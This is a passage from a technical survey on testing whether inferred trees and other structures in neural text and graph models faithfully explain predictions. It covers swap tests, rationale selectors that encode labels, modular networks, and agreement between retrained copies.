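Trivial trees could do well because the tasks need nothing better, or because current models fail to learn the trees that would help. Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, built a dataset to separate these explanations. Each input is a nested arithmetic expression such as

(MAX 2 9 (MIN 4 7) 0)

The answer is always a single digit, here 9. The operations are maximum, minimum, median and the last digit of the sum. There are 90,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Symbols are on average 9.6 levels deep in the correct tree.

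The right tree makes the task easy because a network that follows it only has to keep track of one list at a time. A network that reads from left to right has to store information about every list that is still open, and the number of open lists grows with the depth of nesting.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Network given the correct trees | 98.7 |
| Left-to-right network without trees | 74.4 |
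| Inferred trees, trained with REINFORCE | 64.8 |
| Inferred trees, method of Choi and colleagues | 61.0 |

These are the best scores for each type of model. Both models with inferred trees did worse than the network with no tree. Yet earlier work on natural language inference had found that the same two types of model scored 83.3 and 84.6 percent, compared with 80.9 percent for a network with conventional parse trees. Their success on ordinary language was therefore not evidence that they could infer a tree when a task requires one.

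In *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics*, Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin (2019) solved the task with a modified version of Choi and colleagues' model. They attribute the earlier failures partly to the predictor learning faster than the parser. The predictor adapts to whatever trees the parser produces early on, which makes the parser less likely to produce different ones.

Their model has separate parameters for the parser and the predictor, and they train the parser with REINFORCE. As a baseline, they subtract the reward for the parser's current preferred tree on the same expression, so that the parser is not penalized just because a long expression is hard. They also use proximal policy optimization, which limits how far one update can shift the tree probabilities. This lets the parser safely take several steps per batch and keep up with the predictor.

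The full model averaged 99.2 percent accuracy over five runs. The average fell to 64.0 percent without proximal policy optimization, and to 67.5 percent with a running average of rewards as the baseline, where single runs ranged from 59.4 to 96.0 percent. Accuracy fell to 64.7 percent when the parser and the predictor shared parameters. The full model lost little accuracy on expressions of up to 1,000 symbols, although it was trained on expressions of at most 130.

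With accuracy this high, the trees are very likely right. *Ordered Memory* (2019) checks this directly for a later model and reports 99.9 percent accuracy on ListOps and inferred trees that completely matched the correct ones, with the same result in three runs.

Havrylov and colleagues then trained their model on ordinary language. It classified sentiment with 90.2 percent accuracy, about as well as Choi and colleagues' model, but its trees were close to balanced. On one inference dataset, two of four models produced left-branching trees. So although the parser can learn the correct tree when the answer requires it, it produced trivial shapes on tasks that don't require it. Training settings may explain some of this. Havrylov and colleagues attribute the left-branching trees to the settings that scored best in tuning, which did not encourage exploration and allowed the parser only one update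 at a time.

Even in ListOps, a wrong tree can give the right answer. If a parser mistakenly puts the final 0 of the example above into the inner list, the inner minimum becomes 0 instead of 4, but the answer is still 9. The same mistake in (MIN 8 (MAX 2 9) 4) changes the answer from 4 to 8. Nangia and Bowman show a case where the REINFORCE model got the right answer from a wrong tree. The first three operations in the expression were all sums, so grouping them strangely did little harm.

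### Swapping the structure for one input

Retraining shows whether a task needs the structure, but not whether a given model used its structure for a given prediction. A model that has learned to combine words in the order set by its inferred trees may depend heavily on those trees, even if another model could do equally well with balanced ones. A single prediction may also not depend on the tree even when the task as a whole does, as ListOps shows.

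To test a single prediction, an inspector runs the trained model's encoder and parser as usual, then overwrites the tree before the predictor uses it. The word vectors and weights stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the tree.

Take the sentence "The film is not funny or clever" and two classifiers that display the same dependency tree, with "not" attached to "or" and therefore applying to both adjectives. The probabilities of "negative" in this table are invented:

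| Tree given to the predictor | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed tree | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "not" moved from "or" to "funny" | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| "The" moved from "film" to "is" | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| A left-to-right chain | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| The tree of another seven-word sentence | 0.89 | 0.55 |

None of the swaps changes Model 1's output much. The word "not" may have affected the output through the encoder, or the model may treat "not" as a negative word wherever it attaches. Either way, the tree is not the reason for the label. In Model 2, moving one link flips the label from negative to positive, while moving an unimportant link does almost nothing, so the displayed tree does identify something the prediction depended on.

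Soft structures need more care because the edge probabilities have to remain consistent with each other. In the three-sentence example of the matrix-tree theorem, the link from B to C had a probability of 0.57. If an inspector simply sets that probability to zero, the probabilities of C's possible parents add up to only 0.43, which no mixture of trees can produce. It is better to set the link's weight to zero and recalculate the probabilities. Only two trees then remain, with weights of 1.20 and 1.00, and A is C's parent in both, so the link from A to C now has a probability of 1. A's probability of being the root also rises, from 0.45 to 0.55, so the edit changes more than the link from B to C.

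A common objection is that the predictor was not trained on such trees, so its output might change because the new tree is unfamiliar and not because the old one mattered. This objection is serious when a swap changes the output, as the chain does in Model 2. It is less serious for Model 1, whose output stayed the same even with unfamiliar trees.

One answer is to swap in only trees that the predictor has learned to handle. The SparseMAP classifier of Niculae and colleagues is well suited to this, because its predictor is trained on every tree on the parser's short list. Models that sample trees during training have also been trained on many alternatives. If a predictor has been trained only on averages over all trees, even the parser's best single tree may be unlike its training inputs. For such a model, a small change to the weights is a safer test than a whole new tree.

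However, familiar trees may all share the link that the inspector wants to test, in which case swapping among them can't test it. The inspector then has to use a less familiar tree and compare the effect with that of other equally unusual edits. In Model 2, moving "The" provided this comparison. A more thorough test would move many randomly chosen links, one at a time, and check whether the effect of moving "not" stands out from the others.

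Research on self-explaining graph networks shows why such comparisons matter. These networks output part of the input graph, called a subgraph, to explain each prediction. Researchers have tested them mostly on molecules and synthetic graphs. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) gave trained networks only the explanation subgraph and measured how much the label probabilities changed, with 0 meaning no change. They then did the same with random subgraphs of equal size.

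On molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain, one network scored 0.07 with its own explanations and 0.16 with random subgraphs, so its explanations were better than chance. Another scored 0.22 with its own explanations, though this varied widely between runs, and 0.15 with random subgraphs. On a second set of molecules, a third network had a seemingly perfect score of 0.00 and would have looked the most faithful of all without the comparison, but random subgraphs also scored 0.00.

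An unchanged output can also mislead, because the remaining links may be enough to produce it. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, discuss a classifier that labels a graph positive if it contains at least one link. In a triangle, any one of the three links is sufficient for the label, but removing it changes nothing because two others remain, so it gets the lowest possible necessity score. Similarly, a document classifier might have used the links to "I left early" and "not funny or clever", either of which could be enough for a negative label. It therefore makes sense to remove links in groups as well as one by one.

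Another check is to feed the subgraph given as an explanation back into the network that produced it. If the subgraph contains what the network used, the network should select the same links again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports that existing networks often fail this check. But on datasets where people had marked the correct explanation, mainly the unimportant links changed, and the important ones stayed fairly stable. Failing the check is therefore not always a reason to reject an explanation's main links.

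### When the selection encodes the label

A structure can pass a swap test and still mislead the reader. The clearest examples are models that select a few words from a text and then predict the label from those words alone. Information seems unable to bypass the selected words in these models, since the predictor never sees the rest of the text.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how the selection can nevertheless fail as an explanation. Suppose the selector predicts the label from the whole text, then picks the first word if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive. The predictor can then get the label from the word's position alone. It can reach perfect accuracy, and selecting the other word would flip its output, but the word itself is unrelated to the reason for the label.

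The paper's experiments on beer reviews show something similar in trained models. In one version, the selector received a first guess at the label based on the full text. For a review that called a beer "really cloudy" and "pretty gross", it selected "looks" and two instances of "no".

On sentences about the appearance of beers, this version's predictor reached 87.0 percent accuracy from the selected words, and a classifier given the full text reached 87.1 percent. But another classifier, trained only on the words left out, reached 85.8 percent, so most of the evidence for the label was outside the selection. When the selection was random, a classifier trained on the words left out reached 83.1 percent.

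The proposed remedy adds a third network during training that tries to predict the label from the leftover words. The selector is penalized unless this network does clearly worse than the main predictor. With this penalty, accuracy from the leftover words fell to 73.6 percent, while the main predictor's accuracy fell by less than two points.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested for hidden codes more directly. For several models that select words, they trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For one model, this classifier was right 69.1 percent of the time on film reviews, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 41.4 percent of the time on news articles with four topics, where guessing would give 25 percent. On a dataset of medical evidence, the classifier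 for the same model was right 33.5 percent of the time, barely above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing.

In another experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict the same model's decision using only length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On film reviews, these features predicted the decision 57.8 percent of the time when taken from the selected words, compared with 51.2 percent when taken from the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that neither experiment proves that the predictors used these signals. But the signals were available, and nothing in the training discouraged the predictors from using them.

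The selected words can also obscure the reason for a prediction without acting as a secret code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector might choose a label based on "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed", because it was trained with the predictor and that word produces the chosen label. A reader would see a sensible word and a matching label and would not learn that "Iran" affected the prediction.

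They describe the general problem as a mismatch between what caused the output and how people interpret the explanation. Readers assume that the model chose the words as evidence and then weighed them, but the design guarantees only that the predictor received those words.

Parsers could hide a label in the same way. A parser might produce left-leaning trees for negative reviews and right-leaning ones for positive reviews, and the predictor could learn to recognize the shape. Swapping the tree would then change the label, even though the links didn't mean what a reader would take them to mean. To check for this, an inspector can remove the words from the trees and train a classifier to predict the model's label from the shapes alone. Negative reviews may differ from positive ones in length or grammar, so the inspector also needs to compare the result with the shapes of a conventional parser's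 trees for the same sentences.

### When the steps do not match their names

Modular networks fail in a different way. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the system of Subramanian and colleagues runs this program on a pair of images:

equal(count(find(dogs)), count(filter(black, find(dogs))))

The layout is easy to read. The network should find the dogs, keep the black ones, count both groups and compare the numbers. But training rewards only the final answer, so "find" may pick out only the black dogs. "Filter" then has nothing to remove, and the program can still give the right answer.

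To measure this, Subramanian and colleagues had people mark the correct output of each module for 536 examples. They also gave the networks the correct programs, so a wrong program could not cause errors. The score for how well the modules' outputs matched the human markings could range from 0 to 0.89, because the regions the system could choose from did not always fit the objects.

The most accurate version answered 71.2 percent of the examples correctly, but its match score was only 0.11. Its "count" module had access to the image's visual features, so it could perform the other modules' tasks itself. In one example, it correctly counted three objects although "find" had produced meaningless probabilities. A version with a simpler "count" module, without access to those features, had a match score of 0.28 and answered 69.6 percent correctly.

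The encoder also caused some of the trouble. In an example about llamas eating, "find(llamas)" selected no llamas in the picture, presumably because the vector for "llamas" already reflected "eating" and no llama was eating. Subramanian and colleagues therefore hid the other words from each module. They also trained "find" and "filter" beforehand on examples with known correct outputs. Together, these changes raised the match to 0.47, with accuracy at 68.7 percent.

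Making the modules more faithful does not have to reduce accuracy. In the version that answers questions about text, supplying likely correct outputs for some modules during training brought the modules' outputs much closer to the human annotations and raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

Changing the layout of such a program may well change the answer, so a swap test would show that the layout matters. Showing that "find" finds things would require a separate test that compares each step's output with the operation it is named after.

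An inferred tree has no named modules, but readers still assume they know what each step does. When they see "not" above "funny or clever", they assume that the model negates the phrase at that step. If it does, replacing the adjectives with "dull or stupid" while keeping the tree fixed should push the prediction towards positive. If the prediction stays negative, the model combined the words in the order shown but did not negate the phrase.

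### Rules that a subgraph cannot state

Even a faithful structure may be unable to express the reason for a prediction. Azzolin and colleagues examine self-explaining graph networks that select a small subgraph sufficient for the label. They show that, under ideal conditions, the usual training methods favour the smallest subgraph that still gives the same label.

This works well if the label depends on the presence of a particular shape, such as a ring of atoms. But one classifier might require at least one link in the graph, while another requires every node to have a link. For every graph that both label positive, such as a triangle, the smallest sufficient subgraph is a single link under either rule. A reader therefore couldn't tell which rule the classifier follows, however many of these explanations they saw.

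Rules that require a minimum count cause a similar difficulty. In one of their synthetic tasks, a graph is positive if it contains a cycle and at least two red nodes. A subgraph can show a cycle and two red nodes, but it cannot show that the rule is "at least two", so the reader does not learn whether one red node would have been enough or whether a third would have changed the label. Likewise, a document graph for a review might highlight two complaints without showing whether the classifier needs two.

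Azzolin and colleagues therefore add a second component that applies a simple rule to the nodes' summed features and ignores the links between nodes. On the task with the cycle and the red nodes, the combined network was always right, and removing either component reduced its accuracy to between 50 and 60 percent. The rule component had learned to respond to two or more red nodes, so the subgraph needed to show only the cycle.

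They also tried the design on one text dataset, whose graphs represent sentences from film reviews. With two of the three types of graph network they tested, the combined model used only the rule component and not the links. It reached 87 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent for the same graph networks without the rule.

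## Checking whether retraining gives the same structure

A swap test can show that a trained model relies on its tree, but not whether another training run would have led to the same tree. To check that, researchers train several copies of a model that differ only in their random seed, run them on the same texts and measure how similar their structures are.

### Scoring the agreement between two copies

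The usual measure for constituency trees is bracketing F1. It treats each tree as a set of brackets. Precision P is the share of the first tree's brackets that also occur in the second, recall R is the reverse, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose one copy assigns the wide tree to the phrase "not funny or clever" and another assigns the narrow tree:

| Tree | Brackets |
|---|---|
| (not (funny (or clever))) | "not funny or clever", "funny or clever", "or clever" |
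| ((not funny) (or clever)) | "not funny or clever", "not funny", "or clever" |

The trees share two of their three brackets, so precision, recall and F1 are all 66.7 percent. If every merge joins exactly two units, a tree over n words has n − 1 brackets, so F1 is the share of brackets the two trees have in common. Self-agreement, often reported in papers as "self F1", is the average F1 over all pairs of copies (ten pairs for five copies).

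A score of 66.7 percent is close to chance, because every tree contains the outermost bracket and there are only five ways to bracket four words. Two trees built by merging random neighbours share 61 percent of their brackets on average. The chance level falls as sentences get longer. Zhang (2020), in *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, measured 40.7 percent for random trees on short newspaper sentences and 24.8 percent on a test set with sentences of all lengths. A self-agreement score therefore needs a random baseline from the same texts.

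For dependency trees, the measure is the attachment score, the share of words that have the same head in both trees. If one copy attaches "not" to "or" and another attaches it to "funny", but both give the other three words the same heads, the score is 75 percent.

Two retrained copies of a model agree perfectly if both produce a chain for every sentence, so random trees are not a sufficient baseline. Researchers also compare each copy's trees with trivial ones, such as chains.

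### High agreement from a trivial tree

Williams and colleagues made this check standard for inferred trees. Models that inferred trees had outperformed models that used a conventional parser's trees, possibly because they had learned a better grammar. If so, separately trained copies should learn roughly the same grammar.

They tested two models on natural language inference, ST-Gumbel (from Choi and colleagues) and RL-SPINN. RL-SPINN learns through REINFORCE. It reads from left to right and at each step either takes in the next word or merges the last two items. They trained five copies of each model, with and without an extra network that first reads the sentence in both directions. The copies differed in both the seed and settings such as the learning rate, so the seed alone may not account for all the disagreement.

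The table compares them with SPINN and an LSTM. SPINN has the same design as RL-SPINN but learns to parse from a conventional parser's trees. An LSTM is a standard network that reads from left to right without a tree. Accuracy is for the best copy on MultiNLI, a dataset with many genres of text. The last two columns show bracketing F1 against linguists' trees for newspaper sentences and against left-branching chains. All numbers are percentages.

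| Model | Self-agreement | Accuracy | Match with linguists' trees | Match with left-branching chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel | 49.9 | 69.5 | 19.0 | 32.6 |
| ST-Gumbel without extra network | 41.2 | 67.5 | 22.8 | 30.8 |
| RL-SPINN | 92.7 | 67.3 | 13.2 | 95.0 |
| RL-SPINN without extra network | 98.5 | 67.4 | 13.1 | 99.1 |
| SPINN | 71.5 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 19.3 |
| Random trees | 32.6 | 68.0 | 21.3 | 27.9 |
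| Balanced trees | 100.0 | 68.2 | 21.3 | 21.7 |
| LSTM | – | 69.1 | – | – |

RL-SPINN has by far the highest self-agreement of the trained models, but only because its copies learned to produce almost the same chain for every sentence. This is easy to learn because the model only has to merge whenever it can, regardless of the words. It then works much like an ordinary left-to-right network. Almost all of the few exceptions were in sentences of fewer than seven words.

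The chain accurately shows the order in which RL-SPINN combined the words. But any other sentence of that length would give the same chain, so it doesn't help explain a particular prediction. Even the chain's direction may depend on the settings, because one copy in a preliminary run converged on right-branching trees instead.

ST-Gumbel was slightly more accurate than the LSTM, but its copies shared only half of their brackets, about a quarter of the way from the random baseline to perfect agreement. Even this agreement may overstate how much the copies had learned about sentences. Their trees were nearly as shallow as balanced ones (words averaged 4.1 steps from the root, compared with 3.9 in balanced trees), and a shared tendency toward shallow trees probably produces some agreement by itself. Random trees of the same depth would have been a stricter baseline.

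Some patterns did recur across ST-Gumbel's copies. With the extra network, they joined the first two words of a sentence 77.4 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random and balanced trees. This produces a sensible phrase from "the dog" but not from "Kings frequently". They also joined a negation to the next word about 67 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random trees and 50 percent for balanced ones. In "not at all", this produced the meaningless unit "not at".

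Such habits can mislead someone who reads a single tree. If ST-Gumbel grouped "not funny" in the film review, it may have done so only because it usually joins "not" to the next word, not because it treated "clever" as outside the negation.

### Newer models still disagree

*Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) repeated the check on three newer designs. StructFormer and UDGN learn to fill in hidden words. Each estimates how likely every word is to be the head of every other word and uses these probabilities to limit attention. GPST infers a constituency tree and learns to predict the next word together with the steps that build the tree.

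They trained three copies of each design on about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English, and three more on each of four artificial bracket languages. In a bracket language, every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, so the correct structure is known. The three copies in each set differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data.

In English, copies of the same design differed considerably for all three designs. One copy of StructFormer attached 48 percent of words to the previous word and 32 percent to the next, while in another copy the figures were 32 and 51 percent. GPST's three copies matched left-branching trees at 16, 30 and 40 percent. Arps and colleagues conclude that the structures are not similar to trivial ones, since no copy consistently follows a single direction. But in each copy of StructFormer, at least 80 percent of words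 attached to a direct neighbour, so much of the visible structure is a choice between left and right that can reverse with the seed.

On the bracket languages, only GPST's copies agreed well throughout. StructFormer's low scores there come partly from how the researchers turned its probabilities into a graph. They drew each word under its most likely head, but the model often gave many heads almost the same probability. If one copy gives three candidates 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and another gives them 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, the attachment score counts this as a disagreement even though the predictors receive nearly the same numbers. For soft structures, it is therefore better to compare the edge probabilities as well.

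Agreement between copies also did not indicate which structure was best. On one bracket language, two copies of UDGN had an attachment score of 82 percent with each other, and each agreed less with the third. But the third scored 78 percent against the correct structure, while the two that agreed scored 50 and 48 percent. All the models almost always correctly told well-formed sequences of familiar lengths from ill-formed ones.

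The structures also kept changing within a single run. Arps and colleagues compared versions of the same model saved 1,000 training steps apart. After 50,000 steps, successive versions were similar, with scores of at least 87 percent for GPST, 89 for StructFormer and 95 for UDGN, but the structures never settled completely. The tree a reader sees can therefore depend on when training stopped.

Arps and colleagues suggest that the instability may come from the designs or the training, or from ambiguity about which hierarchy best fits ordinary text.

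### Disagreement when several trees are correct

In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) wrote a small artificial grammar with 19 words, which let them count every valid tree for a sentence. They generated sentences of two to eight words, and 63 percent of the distinct sentences had more than one valid tree. Their model merges neighbouring words and phrases until a single vector represents the sentence, and it is trained to reconstruct the words from that vector.

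They trained four groups of 24 copies on the same data with the same settings. The share of new sentences for which a copy produced a valid tree ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, depending only on the seed. The group medians ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. Right-branching trees were valid for 0.42 of the sentences, so a typical copy in the weakest group did worse than simply using a right-branching tree every time.

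Performance on the training task did not predict which copies had good trees. One copy produced valid trees for every new sentence but reconstructed only 6 percent of the sentences exactly. After further training with the learning rate reset, it reconstructed 85 percent, but only 33 percent of its trees were valid.

Kemal and Lieck then looked for good trees without using the correct answers. They ranked the 24 copies in a group by how often their trees were identical to those of the other copies, kept the top eight, and combined their trees by voting on individual brackets. The resulting consensus trees were valid for an average of 0.93 of the training sentences across seven groups, three of which used newly generated data. A new model trained on those trees also averaged 0.93 on new sentences. Kemal and Lieck did use the correct answers to choose the number eight, however, and they estimate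 that choosing it without them would have lowered the result by about 0.05.

Ranking copies by agreement worked because the failed copies failed in different ways. Across 96 copies, the rank correlation between a copy's agreement with the others and its share of valid trees was 0.86. If most copies had failed in the same way, as RL-SPINN's did, the ranking would have favoured the failed copies.

Good copies could also disagree because they chose different valid trees for the same sentence. In one group, voting on whole trees split the good copies' votes, and only 62% of the winning trees were valid. Voting on brackets raised this to 89%. Low self-agreement on ambiguous sentences therefore does not always mean the trees are bad.

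A consensus tree is useful for finding a grammar but does not explain what any of the copies did. It can combine brackets into a tree that none of them produced.

### A steady score against linguists' trees

Some models vary less than this. *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (Drozdov, Verga and colleagues, 2019) presents DIORA, which learns by predicting each word from the rest of the sentence. It computes a vector for every possible phrase by averaging over the ways to build it. Over five runs, its trees averaged an F1 of 48.9 percent against linguists' trees, with a spread of 0.5 points. With an added rule for punctuation at the end of a sentence, the average was 55.7 percent and the spread was 0.4 points. An earlier model, PRPN, averaged 35.0 percent with a spread of 5.4 points.

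Kemal and Lieck suspect that their model is less stable than DIORA because, unlike DIORA, it has to compress the whole sentence into one vector, but they have not tested this.

DIORA's results show that a model can infer trees without labelled examples and still score about the same each time it is retrained. But the small spread in scores doesn't measure how much the retrained copies agree with each other, because two copies can match linguists' trees equally often while getting different brackets right. Two copies that each score 55.7 percent could in principle share as little as 55.7 + 55.7 − 100 = 11.4 percent of their brackets. They probably share far more, but only a direct comparison of their trees could show it.

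Zhang measured both quantities for ON-LSTM, a language model that reads from left to right and infers a tree from how much information it discards at each word. Over five seeds, its F1 against linguists' trees was 46.4 percent, with a spread of 1.8 points. Its self-agreement was 65.7 percent, well above the 24.8 percent for random trees, but about a third of the brackets differed between copies. Self-agreement also depended on the layer, falling to 38.1 percent for trees from another layer of the same networks.

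Part of the agreement among the ON-LSTM copies came from a shared mistake. In a clause such as "before prices stabilize", linguists keep the three words together, but the copies tended to make their main split just before the verb. Zhang checked 30 such clauses and found this error in 67 to 90 percent of them, depending on the copy. It probably occurs because a left-to-right model processes "before" without access to the later words, which show whether it introduces a clause or a phrase like "before noon". The error is stable and may well reflect how the model works, but it comes from the reading direction and is weak evidence about English grammar.

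### Links that the prediction does not need

One reason retrained copies disagree may be that their explanations include links the prediction does not need. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trace differences between seeds in self-explaining graph networks to this redundancy, which can arise when training puts too little pressure on explanations to be short.

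For example, a document graph for the film review might need only two links to support the label, while training allows five. Two copies could then agree on the two important links but differ on the other three, so their overall agreement would be low. Tai and colleagues found that combining several networks reduces this problem, although redundancy is hard to remove.

Some of these networks also select different links when given their own explanation as input, a related instability called self-inconsistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained networks to select the same links both times. In one example from the paper, this also made the explanations of five separately trained networks more alike.

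*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* attributes the changes to how these networks pass information between neighbouring nodes. Giving some links less weight changes the information that reaches nearby nodes, which changes the scores of other links. A link whose score depends mainly on the two nodes it connects is less affected. The paper proposes lowering link scores that change on the second pass. This adds 4 to 6 percent to the computation, while combining five networks adds about 400 percent. Using both methods identified important links better than combining networks alone, which suggests that the two kinds of instability reveal partly different sets of unnecessary links.

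The two papers on self-inconsistency used the same four datasets, one with synthetic graphs and three with molecules. None contains text, so it is still unclear whether retraining also changes mainly the unimportant links in document graphs.

Links that stay the same after retraining may still not be the reason for a prediction. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that graph neural networks can produce explanations unrelated to how they infer labels.

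### What disagreement rules out

Suppose two copies of a classifier both label "The film is not funny or clever" as negative, one with the wide tree and the other with the narrow tree. These probabilities of "negative" are invented:

| Tree given to the predictor | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide: not (funny or clever) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Narrow: (not funny) or clever | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Copy 1 might negate "funny or clever" as a unit, while Copy 2 might negate "funny" and then use "or" to extend the negative judgement to "clever". Each copy predicts the right label with its own tree and fails with the other's, so both trees can be faithful. Low self-agreement alone is not a reason to reject either tree.

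But the same disagreement could arise if the tree hardly mattered. ST-Gumbel's copies shared only half of their brackets, yet their accuracy was similar, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Each predictor may have adapted to its own parser, or almost any tree may have worked. The network with random trees reached 68.0 percent accuracy, which makes the second explanation plausible but does not rule out the first.

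Exchanging trees between copies would help separate these explanations. If copy 1 is as accurate with copy 2's trees as with its own, it doesn't depend on the differences between them. If its accuracy drops, it may depend on its own trees, but checking this requires a comparison with other unfamiliar trees, as in a swap test.

The situation is different when a separate program explains a finished model. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) reports that GNNExplainer, one such program, can select different links for the same input when it starts from different random values. Between runs, its sets of the six most important links differed by 4.39 on average, on a measure that counts differing links. The model did not change between runs, so this instability counts directly against the explanations. Either at least some of the selections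 are incomplete or wrong, or several sets of links explain the prediction equally well.

An inferred structure that changes with retraining mainly undermines claims that go beyond one trained model. If copies of a model trained on the same data group the words of a sentence differently, one copy's tree is poor evidence about English grammar. It is also poor evidence that the task requires this grouping, since other copies do the task without it.

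Researchers would need to train several copies of a model for each task, using different random seeds, to tell whether the tasks caused a difference like the one Choi and colleagues found. If copies trained for the same task share 80 percent of their brackets and copies trained for different tasks share 50 percent, the task probably matters. If both figures are close to 50 percent, the seed could explain the difference.

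Instability also limits how long an explanation stays valid. A company that retrains its classifier every month cannot assume that last month's trees describe the new version, even if both versions are equally accurate.

A claim about one trained model and one text can hold even if retraining gives a different structure. If copy 1 followed the wide tree and its output falls from 0.90 to 0.40 when the narrow tree replaces it, then the grouping mattered to copy 1's prediction, whatever copy 2 did. To support that claim, an inspector needs the saved model that made the prediction, not a retrained copy.

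Broader claims can also hold for parts of a structure when whole trees vary. Almost every copy may group "funny or clever", for example, just as ST-Gumbel's copies handled negations similarly. It therefore helps to print beside each link or bracket the share of copies that contain it. A bracket found in nine out of ten copies may reflect the data, the task or the design. A bracket found in only one copy can still be part of the reason for that copy's prediction, but it probably won't appear in the next version.

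## Checking document trees for empty shapes and keyword cues

A tree over a document's sentences could show which sentence makes the main point and which others support it. Liu and Lapata presented their inferred trees as this kind of structure, and their accuracy figures seemed to support that claim.

They classified Yelp restaurant reviews (one to five stars), IMDB film reviews (scores from one to ten), Czech film reviews, and speeches from the US House of Representatives, labeled with the speaker's vote on a bill. The table shows accuracy in percent, with and without inferred trees.

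| Attention | Yelp | IMDB | Czech reviews | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 47.5 | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Ordinary | 67.7 | 48.2 | 81.4 | 75.3 |
| Trees over words only | 68.0 | 48.8 | 81.5 | 74.6 |
| Trees over sentences only | 67.8 | 48.6 | 81.1 | 75.2 |
| Both kinds of tree | 68.6 | 49.2 | 82.1 | 76.5 |

Adding the document tree to the trees over words raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points on the reviews and by 1.9 points on the debates.

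Liu and Lapata also printed the best trees for three reviews. In one restaurant review, they read most links as "elaboration", meaning the lower sentence adds information about the upper one. In a Czech review, the model linked two sentences full of praise. The trees were shallow, with average heights between 1.5 and 3.6 on the four datasets. They attributed this mostly to short documents with a simple structure. They did not compare the trees with a discourse parser's output because such parsers usually split sentences into smaller units.

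### Five tasks with four runs each

Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations*, examined the same model more closely. They kept the Yelp and debate tasks and added three that should depend more on how a text is organized. In the first, the model distinguishes very good New York Times science articles from typical ones. The second is the same but controls for topic. In the third, the model compares a Wall Street Journal article with a copy whose sentences are in random order.

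They fixed a bug in the released code and changed each sentence's vector to take in information from the sentence's possible children instead of its possible parents, so that information moves up towards the root. They trained the released and revised versions four times each with different seeds, then did the same with the document tree removed and with both kinds of tree removed. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

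| Task | Full model | Without document tree | Without either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 68.2 (0.2) | 68.1 (0.2) | 68.1 (0.1) |
| Debates | 77.8 (1.8) | 81.4 (1.1) | 77.3 (1.8) |
| Writing quality | 82.7 (1.4) | 82.8 (0.9) | 83.2 (1.3) |
| Writing quality, topic controlled | 81.1 (1.0) | 79.3 (0.9) | 76.2 (1.3) |
| Sentence order | 94.8 (1.1) | 95.1 (0.4) | 94.7 (0.4) |

On the debates, removing the document tree raised accuracy by 3.6 points, or about 13 of the 374 test speeches. Removing it made almost no difference on three other tasks. The document tree helped only on writing quality with topic control, by 1.9 points, and that gain may depend on the revisions, since the original code averaged only 79.6 percent there. The trees over words were more useful. Removing them as well then lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on the debates and 3.1 on topic-controlled writing quality.

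These results also cast doubt on the earlier gain on the debates. It came from single training runs, and at 1.9 points it is about as large as the standard deviation between runs of the full model.

### Vacuous trees

To find out whether document trees that add no accuracy could still describe the text well, Ferracane and colleagues extracted the best trees and looked at their shapes. They kept finding what they call a vacuous tree, in which one of the first two or last two sentences is the root and all other sentences attach directly to it.

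In the next table, a leaf is a sentence with nothing below it, and arc length is the distance between linked sentences relative to document length. The values are averages over four runs.

| Task | Height | Share of leaves | Arc length | Vacuous trees | Vacuous trees, original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 73% | 68% |
| Debates | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 38% | 40% |
| Writing quality | 2.9 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 42% | 28% |
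| Writing quality, topic controlled | 4.0 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 14% | 21% |
| Sentence order | 2.3 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 100% | 56% |

On the sentence-order task, 100 percent of the trees were vacuous, even though the task seems to require attention to how sentences follow each other. The root was always the first sentence of the correctly ordered article. A model could do well by recognizing whether a text starts with a typical opening sentence, which would explain both the high accuracy and the vacuous trees. But with the original code, only 56 percent of the trees were vacuous, at about the same accuracy, so their shape depends partly on the implementation.

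The 14 percent figure for topic-controlled writing quality understates how flat the trees were. Most had a few extra links that kept them from counting as vacuous, but 93 percent of the sentences still had nothing below them.

### The words in the root sentence

Ferracane and colleagues suspected that the model picks a root for its telling words. To check, they measured which words are typical of root sentences, using positive pointwise mutual information. In its usual form, this is

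PPMI(w) = max(0, log [P(w, root) / (P(w) · P(root))])

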